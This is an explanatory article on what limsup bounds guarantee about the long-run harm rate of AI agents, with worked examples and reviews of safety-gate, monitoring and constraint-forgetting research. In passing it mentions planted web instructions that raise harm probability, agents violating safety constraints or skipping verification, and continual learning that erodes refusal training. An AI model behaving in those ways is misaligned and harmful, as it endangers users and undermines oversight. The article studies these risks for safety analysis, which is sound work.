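# Eventual and always guarantees: what a limit superior bound certifies about the harm rate of a long-running AI agent

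## What is a limit superior bound on an agent's harm rate?

A limit superior bound on an agent's harm rate limits the fraction of its actions that do harm in the long run. If the bound is 1%, then for any margin, however small, the fraction eventually stays below 1% plus that margin. The bound doesn't specify when this happens, which could be after a hundred actions or a hundred million. Results of this form are common in the theory of learning systems, and they now appear in work on the safety of AI agents. These agents are programs, usually built around a large language model, that choose and carry out a series of actions with little supervision.

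A limit superior bound naturally suits an agent whose work has no fixed end, and so no last step at which someone could total its mistakes. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes one such product, OpenAI's Dots. These personal agents each have a cloud computer and a browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keep working after the user closes the chat. The mathematics models a long deployment as an infinite sequence of steps, t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, although every real deployment eventually stops.

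### Counting harm

Write h_t for the harm indicator of step t. It is 1 if the action at step t is harmful (or simply wrong, where error is the concern) and 0 otherwise. The running harm rate R_n is the fraction of the first n actions that were harmful:

R_n = (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_n) / n

An agent's harm rate depends on what counts as harmful and what counts as a step. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, use an automatic verifier to decide what counts as harmful. In their running example, a hospital's question-answering model makes an error when its answer fails a rule-based check of dosage, contraindications or guideline citations. Harm that the check cannot detect isn't counted. They also divide by the number of answers the hospital releases rather than the number the model drafts. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), an analysis of how agents come to overlook safety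 constraints, likewise counts safety-critical opportunities rather than turns of dialogue. For example, if an agent reads 9,900 files and sends 100 emails, 10 of them harmful, its harm rate is 0.1% per action but 10% per email.

The per-step harm probability p_t is the probability that action t will be harmful, given everything the agent has read, done and learned up to step t − 1. A complete and correctly labelled log is enough to compute R_n, but it doesn't contain p_t, because each step happens only once and yields a single 0 or 1.

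R_n and p_t can differ widely, and either can be the larger. For example, an agent with 50 harmful actions among its first 10,000 has an R_n of 0.5%. If it then opens a web page with planted instructions that raise p_t, its chance of doing harm at the next step, to 50%, R_n will be about 0.50% after that step if the action is harmless and 0.51% if it is harmful. Another agent might do harm in 100 of its first 1,000 actions before engineers repair the fault and bring p_t down to 0.1%. Its R_n is then 10%, a hundred times p_t, and will take another 10,000 actions, on average, to fall to 1%.

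If p_t never changed and the steps were independent, R_n would converge to p_t by the law of large numbers, and the distinction would hardly matter in the long run. When p_t does change, R_n follows the average of p_1 to p_n instead, which can be low even if p_t is sometimes high. Suppose p_t is 50% at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and every later power of two, and zero at all other steps. The first million steps include 20 powers of two, so the expected number of harmful actions is only ten. R_n goes to zero, but p_t keeps returning to 50% forever. A bound on the long-run value of R_n therefore doesn't bound p_t, even in the long run. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* makes a similar distinction between a 0-or-1 indicator of violation and a hazard, which is the chance of a violation at the next opportunity after a history without any.

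### The limit superior

A running harm rate may never settle on a single value, and then it has no ordinary limit for a theorem to bound. But every sequence of rates has a limit superior, or limsup, which is the largest value that the sequence keeps returning to or coming arbitrarily close to, no matter how far along it is.

The exact definition needs a way to cut a deployment in two. The prefix of length n is the first n steps, and the tail is everything after them. For each starting step m, take the supremum of the rates from m onward, which is the smallest number that none of R_m, R_(m+1), R_(m+2), … exceeds. Usually this is just their maximum. The more general word is there because a sequence that climbs towards 1% without ever reaching it has no maximum, though its supremum is 1%. As m grows, the tail loses terms and gains none, so its supremum can fall or stay put but cannot rise. A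 quantity that never rises and cannot drop below zero must approach some limit, and that limit is the limsup:

limsup R_n = lim (m → ∞) sup { R_n : n ≥ m }

Three invented agents show the calculation at work.

The steady agent does harm at steps 100, 200, 300 and so on. Its harm rate is exactly 1% at each of those steps and lower in between. The dips shrink over time, so the rate converges to 1%. Every tail of the sequence includes a multiple of 100, so the supremum of every tail is 1%, and the limsup is therefore also 1%.

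The oscillating agent alternates between harmful and harmless stretches, each twice as long as the one before. It is harmful at step 1, harmless at steps 2 and 3, harmful from 4 to 7, harmless from 8 to 15, and so on. R_n is 1/3 at the end of every harmless stretch. At the ends of the harmful stretches, the values are 1, 5/7, 21/31, 85/127, decreasing towards 2/3. R_n keeps moving between 1/3 and these peaks, so it has no limit, but its limsup is 2/3.

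The third agent's first 1,000 actions are all harmful, and after that only every 200th action is. The early harmful actions stay in the numerator, but their contribution to the harm rate shrinks toward zero as n grows. The limsup is therefore 0.5%, the agent's harm rate after the first 1,000 actions.

| Tail starts at step | Steady agent: supremum | Oscillating agent: supremum | Bad start: supremum |
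|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 66.68% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 66.67% | 10.45% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 66.67% | 1.495% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 66.67% | 0.5995% |
| limsup | 1% | 2/3 | 0.5% |

### "For every n" and "in the limit"

Compare two statements about an agent:

- R_n is at most 1% for every n.
- limsup R_n is at most 1%.

An always guarantee of 1% means that the harm rate R_n is at most 1% at every step n, starting from the first. An eventual guarantee of 1%, written lim sup R_n ≤ 1%, means that for every margin ε > 0 there is a step N such that R_n ≤ 1% + ε for all n ≥ N. The eventual guarantee sets no limit on how large N may be. An always guarantee implies the eventual guarantee at the same level, but not the reverse.

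The steady agent satisfies both statements. The agent with the bad start satisfies only the second, and its rate stays above 1% until just before step 199,000, which is more than six months at a thousand actions a day. The rate falls to 1% after roughly 199 times as many steps as the bad start lasted. If the first million actions were harmful, the rate would reach 1% at about step 199 million, and the limsup would still be 0.5%.

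Taken literally, the always guarantee is very strict. A single harmful action in the first 99 steps breaks it, since 1/99 is more than 1%. The second harmful action can't come before step 200, or the third before step 300. Hardly any system that acts at random could meet this, so always guarantees in practice usually include an allowance that starts large and shrinks as evidence accumulates. Khosravi and Huo prove such a guarantee for a hospital whose contract caps errors at a level α, which is 5% of released answers. Their bound on the running error rate holds at all steps at once, and equals α plus an allowance for drift in the model, plus a term that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers released. They then derive the eventual guarantee as a corollary. If the number of released answers grows without end and the drift allowance goes to zero, the limsup of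 the error rate is at most α. The corollary alone would not be enough for the hospital, because an early cluster of failures would already breach the contract.

Eventual guarantees often appear in different notation. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) describes a filter that checks a controller's proposed actions against an estimate of how safe the next state will be. Its theorem bounds the proportion of violations over the whole history by α + o(1). The symbol o(1) stands for any quantity that goes to zero, at whatever speed, so the theorem means that the limsup of this proportion is at most α. As the paper states, the filter can therefore still let through a violating action at particular moments.

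### "Almost surely" and "with probability at least 1 − δ"

An agent's behaviour is partly random because language models sample their outputs, and users and web pages vary. The same agent could therefore produce many different runs. A run is one complete history from the first step on. A guarantee needs a second qualifier specifying which runs it covers.

"Almost surely" means with probability one. Someone who tosses a fair coin forever will almost surely see heads at some point, because an endless row of tails is conceivable but has probability zero. *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, a forum post about agents that learn what people value, gives the example of cosmic rays flipping bits in an agent's memory. If a cosmic ray has some tiny chance of flipping a given bit, the long-run share of flips almost surely approaches that chance.

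Even when a limsup bound holds with probability one, it doesn't give a date after which the harm rate stays near or below the bound. Suppose that after each bad stretch of 1,000 steps, a coin toss decides whether another one follows. The bad start ends with probability one, so the limsup is 0.5% with probability one. But for any step chosen in advance, there is a positive probability that the agent is still in its bad start at that step. Each run has its own N, and there may be no single N that works for every run.

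"With probability at least 1 − δ" is weaker than "almost surely" because it allows the guarantee to fail, possibly badly, on a fraction δ of runs. If δ is 0.05, it may fail in one deployment in twenty, and the operator won't necessarily know which. The steps a guarantee covers and the probability with which it holds can vary independently. The safety-filter theorem is eventual and holds with probability one, while Khosravi and Huo's main theorem covers every step and holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Their corollary about the limsup has the same probability bound, so it is not an almost-sure guarantee.

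Word order matters here too. "With probability at least 95%, the bound holds at all steps" means that the bound never fails in at least 95% of runs. "At each step, the bound holds with probability at least 95%" allows the bound to fail at some step in nearly every run.

### Why the question arises for AI agents

One reason is that agents run for a long time, and not only in consumer products. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour et al., 2026) reports that agents increasingly hold persistent roles, such as looking after one code repository or answering questions about one database. Over so many steps, a long-run rate at least looks like the relevant quantity.

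Another reason is that some agents keep learning after release. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish three levels at which this can happen: in the context window, where what the system learns lasts only until the session ends; in an external store of memories or files that persists across sessions; and in the system's parameters, including the model's weights. They call a system "frozen" if it has none of these mechanisms.

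Learning of this kind can change an agent substantially even when its weights stay fixed. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents with an external memory of verdicts and corrections solved 22 of 84 tasks they had previously failed. When Mirtaheri and colleagues let a small model reread its own past attempts, its average success over four environments rose from 28.8% to 49.4%, but it also frequently skipped inspecting and verifying the task at hand. They did not measure harm, but p_t could move in either direction when an agent succeeds more often on average while dropping its checks. A harm rate from before such a change is therefore weak evidence about the rate after it.

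The last reason is that many theorems about learners hold only in the limit, partly because a limit requires fewer assumptions. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, a framework for estimating and regulating the risk of a deployed system, prove separate results for compliance with a risk budget over a finite horizon and in the long run. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, also prove both kinds of result, and their stronger one needs an extra assumption. Their results concern training steps rather than actions in deployment, but the structure is the same. An appendix derives safety in the limit of training from two assumptions: that the predictor becomes accurate, and that a perfectly accurate one, behind its guardrail, would be safe enough. Training could still produce dangerous predictors along the way. Their main theorem bounds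 the probability of a dangerous predictor at every training step, but it also assumes that, among predictors that fit the training objective about equally well, training does not make dangerous ones much more common than they were at the start. They write that readers who doubt this assumption can fall back on the limit result.

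## What follows from such a bound, and what does not?

A limsup bound of L holds exactly when, for every margin d above zero, R_n is above L + d at only finitely many steps. The number of such steps could be zero, ten or a trillion.

### Why the margin is there

The supremum S_m of the rates from step m onward falls towards the limsup as m grows. If the limsup is at most L, then for any d > 0 there is a step N for which S_N is below L + d. No rate from step N onward exceeds L + d, so any rate that does must occur in the first N − 1 steps.

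The converse also holds. If only finitely many rates are above L + d, then S_m is at most L + d for all large m, so the limsup is also at most L + d. If this is true for every positive d, the limsup is at most L. The bound is therefore equivalent to the counting statement.

A limsup of L means that the rate exceeds L by any fixed positive margin only finitely often, but it can still exceed L itself infinitely often. For example, the sequence L + 1/n has limsup L, yet every term is above L. A real harm rate can behave in much the same way. If each of the steady agent's harmful actions moves from the end of its block of a hundred steps to the start, the harm occurs at steps 1, 101, 201 and so on. The agent's rate, which was never above 1% before the change, is now above 1% at 99 of every 100 steps, forever, but its limsup is still 1%. The rate eventually stays at or below any threshold higher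 than 1%. It is last above 1.01% at step 9,801 and last above 1.001% at step 98,901.

Banerjee and Raju give a similar warning about one of their results. In CENTRY, the datasets, the hardware and the model each have a risk rating between 0 and 1, and a budget that the rating should stay within. Under fairly strong assumptions, they prove that any excess over the budgets almost surely shrinks to zero. As they note, this doesn't imply that the violations stop after a finite time, because the ratings could keep exceeding the budgets by smaller and smaller amounts.

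If an operator sets an alarm at exactly L, it could go off infinitely many times on an agent that satisfies the bound. An operator who needs a guarantee that the rate eventually stays at or below 1% needs a theorem with an L below 1%, such as 0.9%.

### Theorems that supply a date

A limsup bound alone does not limit when the last exceedance can come, but some theorems do. In *Conformal Decision Theory*, Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) prove that, after a short initial period, a controller's average loss at every step t is at most a target plus C/t, where C depends on the controller's settings. If C were 50, the average could be at most 0.1 percentage points above the target after step 50,000.

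In other cases the date is missing from the theorem's conclusion but follows from its assumptions. Banerjee and Raju measure the total violation V_t at time t by squaring each rating's excess over its budget and adding up the squares. They assume that, whatever has happened so far, the expected change in V over the next step is at most −cV_t + e, where c is a fixed fraction and e a fixed error. They conclude that the limsup of the expected violation is at most e/c. But applying the assumption over and over gives a bound at every step:

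E[V_t] ≤ (1 − c)^(t−1) E[V_1] + e/c

With c = 10%, e = 0.001 and a starting value of 1, the limsup bound is 0.01, and the expected violation is below 0.02 from step 45 onward. Both figures depend on the assumed condition. Banerjee and Raju call conditions of this type strong, and write that someone has to establish them for each system. Also, V depends on estimated risk ratings, so a small V means little harm only if the estimates are good.

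### How far chance carries the rate above L

If an agent does harm with probability L at every step, independently of the past, then by the strong law of large numbers its harm rate converges to L almost surely, so the limsup of that rate is L. *Prediction with eventual almost sure guarantees* (2020) states this law as a guarantee that, for any ε above zero, the average is eventually within ε of the true mean, almost surely. The paper mainly studies a stricter requirement, that a predictor make only finitely many errors with probability one, for example when predicting whether the entropy of an unknown distribution is at least 100. Such a predictor has a long-run error rate of zero, whereas the agent almost surely does harm infinitely often if L is positive.

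This agent's rate is above L infinitely often, and also below L infinitely often. The law of the iterated logarithm, which Khinchin first proved in 1924, gives the size of these excursions. Consider the quantity

√( 2 L (1 − L) ln ln n / n )

R_n − L almost surely exceeds the bound only finitely often if the bound is multiplied by any constant slightly above 1, but infinitely often if the constant is slightly below 1.

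For L = 1% and n = one million, the quantity is about 0.023 percentage points, or 228 harmful actions on top of the expected 10,000. That is about 2.3 standard deviations. At n = 100 million it falls to 0.0024 percentage points, which is about 2,400 extra harmful actions. The number of extra harmful actions keeps growing with n, even though the excess in the rate goes to zero.

The law is also a limit statement, so it doesn't imply that an excess of 0.023 points will occur near step one million, or rule out a larger one there. It does suggest how small a margin can be for a stable agent after a million independent steps. If an agent's p_t drifts or jumps, its rate at that point can be much further from its limsup.

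### Adding a lower bound

An upper bound of 1% on the limsup allows for an agent that never does any harm. Suppose a theorem also gives a lower bound, so that the limsup is between 0.9% and 1%. Then for every margin d > 0, the rate is eventually below 1% + d, and it is above 0.9% − d infinitely often. If it were above 0.9% − d only finitely often, it would eventually stay at or below that value, and so the limsup would be at most 0.9% − d, which contradicts the lower bound. If the two bounds are both equal to L, the rate is eventually below L + d and infinitely often above L − d.

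The lower bound adds that, however long the agent runs, its harm rate will come back to about 0.9% or higher. The theorem doesn't limit the gaps between these returns. But a running average moves slowly late in a run, so no late return can be brief. If the rate is 1% at step n, it takes n/9 harmless actions in a row to bring it down to 0.9%. After a return to 1% at step one million, the rate therefore stays above 0.9% for at least another 111,000 steps.

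What a lower bound implies depends on which agents it covers. It may apply to the agent in question, as above, but many lower bounds in learning theory apply to a whole class of methods and mean that, for any method in the class, there is some environment where it does at least this badly. When such a lower bound matches the upper bound, nobody can improve the upper bound without further assumptions. A particular deployed agent may still have a rate well below the bound, since its environment may be an easier one.

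No published theorem seems to bound the limsup of a deployed agent's harm rate from both sides. Khosravi and Huo's limsup corollary gives only an upper bound, as do the limsup results in CENTRY. Khosravi and Huo do prove matching upper and lower bounds on the time needed to certify a confidence threshold above which the hospital's model may release its answers. The expected time grows in proportion to log(1/δ) divided by the square of the safety margin, which is roughly how far the error rate at that threshold lies below the contract's cap. Their lower bound applies to every sequential test, so it is the type of bound that concerns a class of methods.

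Even tight upper and lower bounds on the limsup of the harm rate do not constrain any finite prefix of the agent's actions. An agent whose harm rate has a limsup between 0.9% and 1% could do harm in all of its first ten million actions, or in none of them.

### The values in between

A limit point of the rate is a value that the rate keeps returning to or coming arbitrarily close to. The limsup is the largest limit point, and the limit inferior, or liminf, is the smallest. For a running harm rate, every value between the two is also a limit point.

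This is because one action can change the average only slightly:

R_(n+1) − R_n = (h_(n+1) − R_n) / (n + 1)

The numerator lies between −1 and 1, so the rate changes by at most 1/(n+1). Take any value v strictly between the liminf and the limsup. The rate is below v infinitely often and above v infinitely often, so it crosses v upwards infinitely often. At each crossing, R_n is at or below v and R_(n+1) is above it, so R_n is within 1/(n+1) of v. These distances go to zero as n grows, so v is a limit point.

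The argument works only if the steps are small. If an agent alternates between harmful and harmless actions, its harm indicator h_t jumps between 0 and 1 forever, so the only limit points of h_t are 0 and 1. The agent's running harm rate converges to 1/2.

The harm rate of the oscillating agent, whose harmful and harmless stretches double in length, moves back and forth across the whole interval from 1/3 to about 2/3. At step 1,023, the end of a harmless stretch, the agent has done harm 341 times and its rate is exactly 1/3. The next 1,024 actions are all harmful. The rate reaches exactly 1/2 after 341 of them, at step 1,364, and 1,365/2,047, just above 2/3, at step 2,047. During the harmless stretch that follows, the rate falls to 1/2 at step 2,730 and 1/3 at step 4,095.

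Suppose a harmful stretch begins after step m. The rate reaches a value v between 1/3 and 2/3 after about m(v − 1/3)/(1 − v) further steps. This happens in every cycle for every v in that range, so its limit points are all the numbers from 1/3 to 2/3.

An operator who checked this agent's rate only at the ends of harmless stretches would record 1/3 every time, which would look like a settled rate. Checking only at the ends of harmful stretches would give values approaching 2/3, which would also look settled.

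### Changing the beginning

Changing a finite prefix of a run does not change the limsup of its harm rate. If two runs agree after their first m actions, their counts of harmful actions never differ by more than m, so their rates at step n differ by at most m/n. This difference goes to zero as n grows, so the two runs have the same limsup, the same liminf and the same limit points in between.

Suppose an agent takes one action a second, and its first million actions are all harmful and the rest harmless. The harmful period lasts about eleven and a half days. After it, R_n is one million divided by n, which goes to zero, so the limsup is 0, the best possible value. But R_n stays above 1% until step 100 million, about three years after the start, and above 0.1% until step one billion, after almost 32 years. As Khosravi and Huo point out, averages cannot undo an incident that has already occurred.

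Suppose an agent takes one action per second, and its first million actions are harmless but all later ones are harmful. Its harm rate is zero for the first eleven and a half days. The rate passes 1% less than three hours after the change, reaches 50% at step two million, and tends to 100%. The limsup is therefore 1, the worst possible value.

Something like this could happen to an agent that learns. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that continual learning updates the same weights that store a model's training to refuse harmful requests, so aggressive learning in deployment might gradually overwrite that training. In the article's example, the coding assistant CodeBot refuses to write malware and follows secure-coding guidelines when evaluators test it before release, but those tests cover only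 the weights it had then. The article argues only that such a change could happen, and it gives no reason to expect one as sudden and total as the one above. However, the running rate would also react slowly to a gradual change.

If its assumptions hold throughout the deployment, a limsup bound of 1% rules out the agent that turns permanently harmful, because the harm rate can't rise above 1% and stay there. No number of safe actions before the change could rule out that agent. The bound doesn't rule out the agent that takes a million harmful actions at the start. It also doesn't limit the harm rate of a deployment that ends after T steps, because any T actions followed by an endless series of harmless ones form a run with limsup 0.

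The invariance also depends on a denominator that keeps growing, and the limsup corollary of Khosravi and Huo requires this of the number of released answers. If a hospital's model released 100 answers, 8 of them wrong, and then withheld everything, its error rate would stay at 8% forever. The limsup would also be 8%, determined entirely by those first 100 answers.

### A finite wait with an infinite average

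A bad start of random length can be finite on almost every run and still have no finite average.

Suppose an agent starts out harmful because of a fault, and each failed attempt at repair makes the next less likely to work. Let T be the number of harmful actions before the fault is gone for good, with

P(T > n) = 1/(n + 1)

Suppose an agent has a fault that causes one harmful action at every step up to step T and none afterwards. If the fault has lasted n − 1 steps, its chance of ending with step n is 1/(n + 1), so half of all runs have only one harmful action. The probability that the fault lasts beyond step n is also 1/(n + 1). This goes to zero as n grows, so T is almost surely finite and the limsup of the harm rate is almost surely 0. But the mean of T is the sum of P(T > n) over all n from zero, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ⋯, which diverges, so the expected number of harmful actions is infinite.

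The expected number of harmful actions grows slowly, reaching only about 14 over the first million steps. But the harm is distributed very unevenly. Out of a million copies of the agent, we can expect about one to do harm at every one of those steps. The wait until the harm rate has fallen to 1% is 100 times T, so its mean is also infinite.

Still, an almost-sure limsup bound L implies that for any margin d > 0 and probability δ > 0, there is a step N such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rate stays at or below L + d from N onward. This is because the rate exceeds L + d only finitely many times on almost every run, so the probability that it does so at or after step N falls to zero as N grows. For the agent with the fault, T is at most 999 on 99.9% of runs, and on those the rate is at or below 1% from step 99,900 onward. This step can be calculated because the distribution of T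 is known, whereas the bound alone guarantees that a suitable N exists but gives no way to find it.

### Bounds on p_t and bounds on R_n

Some limit theorems describe the state of the system at step t instead of an average over its history. For example, the limit result of Bengio and colleagues shows that after some point in training, each predictor is itself close to an acceptable level of danger, which a good average would not imply.

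For a deployed agent, the corresponding quantity is p_t. If the limsup of p_t is at most L on almost every run, then the limsup of R_n is almost surely at most L too. The proof splits R_n into two parts:

R_n = (p_1 + … + p_n)/n + [(h_1 − p_1) + … + (h_n − p_n)]/n

In the first part, p_t is below L + d from some step N onward. The terms before N contribute at most N/n, which goes to zero, so the limsup of the first part is at most L. In the second part, each difference h_t − p_t has mean zero given the past and lies between −1 and 1. A version of the strong law of large numbers covers such differences even when the steps depend on one another, so the second part goes to zero almost surely.

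A low R_n in the long run does not imply a low limsup of p_t, as the agent with a p_t of 50% at every power of two showed. This remains true even if the dangerous steps are more frequent and harm at them is certain. For example, if an agent does harm at every step that is a perfect square and at no other step, R_n is about 1/√n and goes to zero, while the limsup of p_t is 1.

A low limsup of R_n does limit how common the dangerous steps can be. By the same split, the average of p_1 to p_n almost surely has the same limsup as R_n. If that limsup is at most 1%, then in the long run p_t can be 50% or higher at no more than 2% of steps, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 1%. Similarly, if the limsup is at least 0.9%, then almost surely p_t is above 0.9% − d infinitely often, for every d > 0.

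These results require p_t to be conditioned on the whole history. Suppose that one in every hundred copies of an agent has a defect that makes all of its actions harmful, and that the rest are always safe. For a copy picked at random, the probability of harm at any given step is 1%, but the harm rate of a single run is 100% if the copy is defective and zero otherwise. A limsup bound on the unconditional probability of harm at step t therefore doesn't rule out a deployment in which every action is harmful.

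The limsup conclusions in CENTRY are of this overall type, because they bound the expected size and the probability of a budget violation at time t. Banerjee and Raju's assumption is stronger. It must hold given any history, so it also limits the long-run average violation to the same level, e/c, on almost every run. This limit does not follow from the conclusions alone.

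## Does a low long-run rate limit how many harmful actions occur, or how severe they are?

The number of harmful actions among the first n is n × R_n. If the limsup of R_n is above zero, this number grows without end, because a fixed number divided by n goes to zero. If the limsup is zero, the number grows more slowly than n, but it may still grow without end. For example, the agent that does harm only at perfect squares does harm 1,000 times by step one million and 31,622 times by step one billion, although its rate goes to zero.

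### When does the harm stop?

Let P(h_t = 1) be the probability, calculated before deployment, that an agent acting partly at random causes harm at step t. How many harmful actions occur depends on whether the sum of these probabilities over all steps is finite or infinite, and the Borel–Cantelli lemmas cover these two cases.

- First lemma: if the sum of P(h_t = 1) over all t is finite, then almost surely only finitely many actions are harmful.
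- Second lemma: if the sum is infinite and the steps are independent, then almost surely infinitely many actions are harmful.

The first lemma doesn't need independence, because the sum is the expected total number of harmful actions, and a count with a finite expectation is finite with probability one. The second lemma does need independence. In the earlier example of an agent with one defective copy in a hundred, a random copy has a 1% probability of harm at every step, so the sum is infinite, yet 99 copies in 100 never do any harm.

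Paul Lévy's later extension handles dependent steps by using p_t, the probability that action t is harmful given the history so far. On almost every run, infinitely many actions are harmful if the sum p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + … is infinite along that run, and only finitely many are harmful if the sum is finite.

Consider two agents whose steps are independent. The first has p_t = 1/(t + 1), so its chance of harm is 1/2 at step 1, 1/3 at step 2, and so on. These probabilities add up to infinity. Its chance of doing no harm in the first n steps is

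(1/2) × (2/3) × (3/4) × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

which goes to zero. The second agent has p_t = 1/(t + 1)², and these probabilities add up to about 0.645. Its chance of a harmless action at step t is t(t + 2)/(t + 1)². When these fractions are multiplied together, most factors cancel, and the chance of no harm in the first n steps is

(n + 2) / (2(n + 1))

which falls towards 1/2.

| Steps | p_t = 1/(t+1): expected harms | Chance of at least one | p_t = 1/(t+1)²: expected harms | Chance of at least one |
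|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.02 | 90.9% | 0.558 | 45.5% |
| 1,000 | 6.49 | 99.9% | 0.644 | 49.95% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.39 | 99.9999% | 0.645 | 50.0% |

Both agents have a harm rate that goes to zero, so a limsup bound doesn't distinguish them. The first will always do harm again, but the waits get longer. After step m, it has an even chance of reaching about step 2m without another harmful action. The second almost surely stops doing harm, and its chance of any harm after step m is only 1/(m + 2). But half of its runs contain at least one harmful action, so a guarantee of finitely many harmful actions is much weaker than a guarantee of none.

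### A small hazard that never goes away

The theorem in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* concerns the first violation of a safety constraint. Suppose that, after any history without a violation, the chance of one at the k-th safety-critical opportunity is at least e_k. If e_1 + e_2 + e_3 + … is infinite, a violation almost surely happens. This is because the chance of no violation in the first n opportunities is at most (1 − e_1)(1 − e_2)…(1 − e_n). Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), this product is at most the exponential of −(e_1 + … + e_n), which goes to zero as n grows. The opportunities can depend on each other in any way, because the lower bound e_k applies after every history without a violation.

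A constant hazard of 0.1% therefore makes a violation eventually certain. The chance reaches 50% after 693 opportunities and 99% after 4,603. A positive hazard that shrinks quickly does not guarantee one. In the paper's counterexample, the opportunities are independent, with hazards of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the chance of remaining safe forever is about 29%.

The paper's benchmark only partly answers whether real agents have a persistent hazard. In each of 103 scenarios, a user gives a task and a safety constraint, such as backing up a file before deleting it. After roughly 6,000 tokens of unrelated conversation, the user asks the agent to resume the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in 12.4% of runs when the user didn't repeat the constraint and in 1.0% when the user did. At a constant hazard of 12.4%, the chance of at least one violation in ten such opportunities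 would be 73%. But the benchmark gives an average over scenarios, each with its own history, while the theorem requires a lower bound on the hazard after every safe history. The same average could come from an agent that always fails on some types of task and never on others, and someone who used it only for the second type would face no hazard.

The paper's defence, STAR-Guard, puts the relevant constraint back into the agent's context and checks each proposed action against it before the action runs. With this defence, GPT-5.5 had no violations in 515 runs. If the check catches every violation, the hazard is zero and the theorem no longer applies. But the check depends on a language model to extract and reactivate the right constraint. Even with a remaining hazard of 0.1%, 515 independent runs would have no violations about 60% of the time, and if that hazard persisted, a violation would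 still be certain in the long run.

### Violations that shrink without stopping

A harm indicator can only be 0 or 1, so if it goes to zero, the harm has stopped. Banerjee and Raju note that the budget violations they study can shrink to zero without ever stopping, for instance if a rating is over its budget by 1/t at every step t.

Their assumptions do limit larger violations. Recall that V_t is the sum of the squared excesses, and that its expected change over a step is at most −cV_t plus an error. For their almost-sure result they let the error e_t vary over time, and they require the expected errors to have a finite sum. Taking expectations and adding the condition up over all steps gives

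c × (E[V_1] + E[V_2] + …) ≤ E[V_1] + (E[e_1] + E[e_2] + …)

If any rating is over budget by d or more, V_t is at least d². The probability of this at step t is at most E[V_t]/d², and these probabilities have a finite sum. By the first Borel–Cantelli lemma, excesses of d or more almost surely occur at only finitely many steps. Summing the same bound over all steps limits the expected number of such steps. With c = 10%, an initial violation of 1 and expected errors that add up to 1, ratings would be over budget by 0.1 or more at no more than 2,000 steps on average. This figure counts the steps at which estimated ratings are over budget, not the number of harmful actions.

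### Counting unsafe changes in a self-improving system

A system that modifies itself raises a similar question about how many unsafe modifications it will adopt. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, models a system that proposes a change to its own parameters at each step n, and a gate that accepts or rejects the proposal. Let f_n be the probability that the gate accepts a proposal if it is unsafe, and s_n the probability that it accepts one if it is safe. Scrivens requires two "dual conditions":

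- f_1 + f_2 + f_3 + … is finite (bounded risk).
- s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + … is infinite (unbounded usefulness).

The second condition is there because a gate that rejects everything meets the first one.

Under the first condition, the system almost surely adopts only finitely many unsafe changes. If the steps are independent and no f_n equals 1, there is also a positive probability that it never adopts any. At one point Scrivens calls such a system "almost surely safe", which is too strong. For example, f_n = 1/(n + 1)² meets the condition, but the gate has a 50% chance of letting at least one unsafe change through if every proposal is unsafe. A single unsafe change may also be enough to do lasting damage. The effects of a harmful action may last too, but an unsafe change itself stays in the system and can raise p_t at every later step.

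Scrivens then argues that a gate which classifies proposals can't meet both conditions. The gate works from a set of features of each proposal, and the argument assumes that safe and unsafe proposals overlap: any region of feature space where safe proposals can fall is one where unsafe proposals can fall too. The gate then can't accept any safe proposals without risking some unsafe ones. A standard inequality makes this precise:

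s_n ≤ C × f_n^β

The constant C and the exponent β, which is below 1, depend on how different the two distributions are. Suppose f_n = 1/n² and β = 0.75. Then s_n is at most C/n^1.5, which has a finite sum over n, so the expected number of safe changes the system adopts is also finite. The same argument works whenever f_n shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1, as long as the distributions are not too far apart.

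This argument doesn't work for every sequence with a finite sum. Scrivens gives the exception f_n = 1/(n ln² n), which has a finite sum, although the sum of f_n^β is infinite for every β below 1. If the features of safe and unsafe proposals follow two overlapping bell curves with the same spread, the best classifier meets both conditions with this sequence, so classification and the dual conditions are compatible in principle.

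The finite-horizon result is more useful in practice. Scrivens calculates the largest possible value of s_1 + … + s_N when f_1 + … + f_N must stay within a budget. For bell curves one standard deviation apart, a million steps and a budget of 1, the maximum is about 87. If a gate accepted half of all safe proposals, the sum would be 500,000. The budget is not especially strict, because if all million proposals were unsafe, the gate would still have about a 63% chance of letting at least one through.

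Scrivens avoids this problem by verifying proposals instead of classifying them. Verification starts from parameters that are known to be safe with a margin m, such as those of a robot controller that stays at least m away from every obstacle in a fixed set of test scenarios. If moving the parameters by a distance x can change the robot's path by at most Lx, then any controller within distance m/L of the original is also safe in those scenarios. A gate that accepts exactly these controllers has f_n = 0 and can still have a positive s_n.

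This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the overlap assumption is false inside the ball of radius m/L, where every proposal is safe. The ball test also accepts or rejects proposals, so the relevant difference seems to be whether anyone has identified a region containing only safe proposals, rather than whether the gate counts as a classifier or a verifier. Scrivens lists similar exceptions, including a system that restricts its changes to a pre-verified subspace.

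The experiments in a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), make the escape look less impressive. They use a 240-parameter neural controller that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. Eighteen classifier gates failed the dual conditions, including a deep network with 100% training accuracy. But any classifier with a fixed positive false-acceptance rate fails them, because a positive constant summed infinitely many times is infinite. Testing the theorem's trade-off would require gates that become stricter at the right speed.

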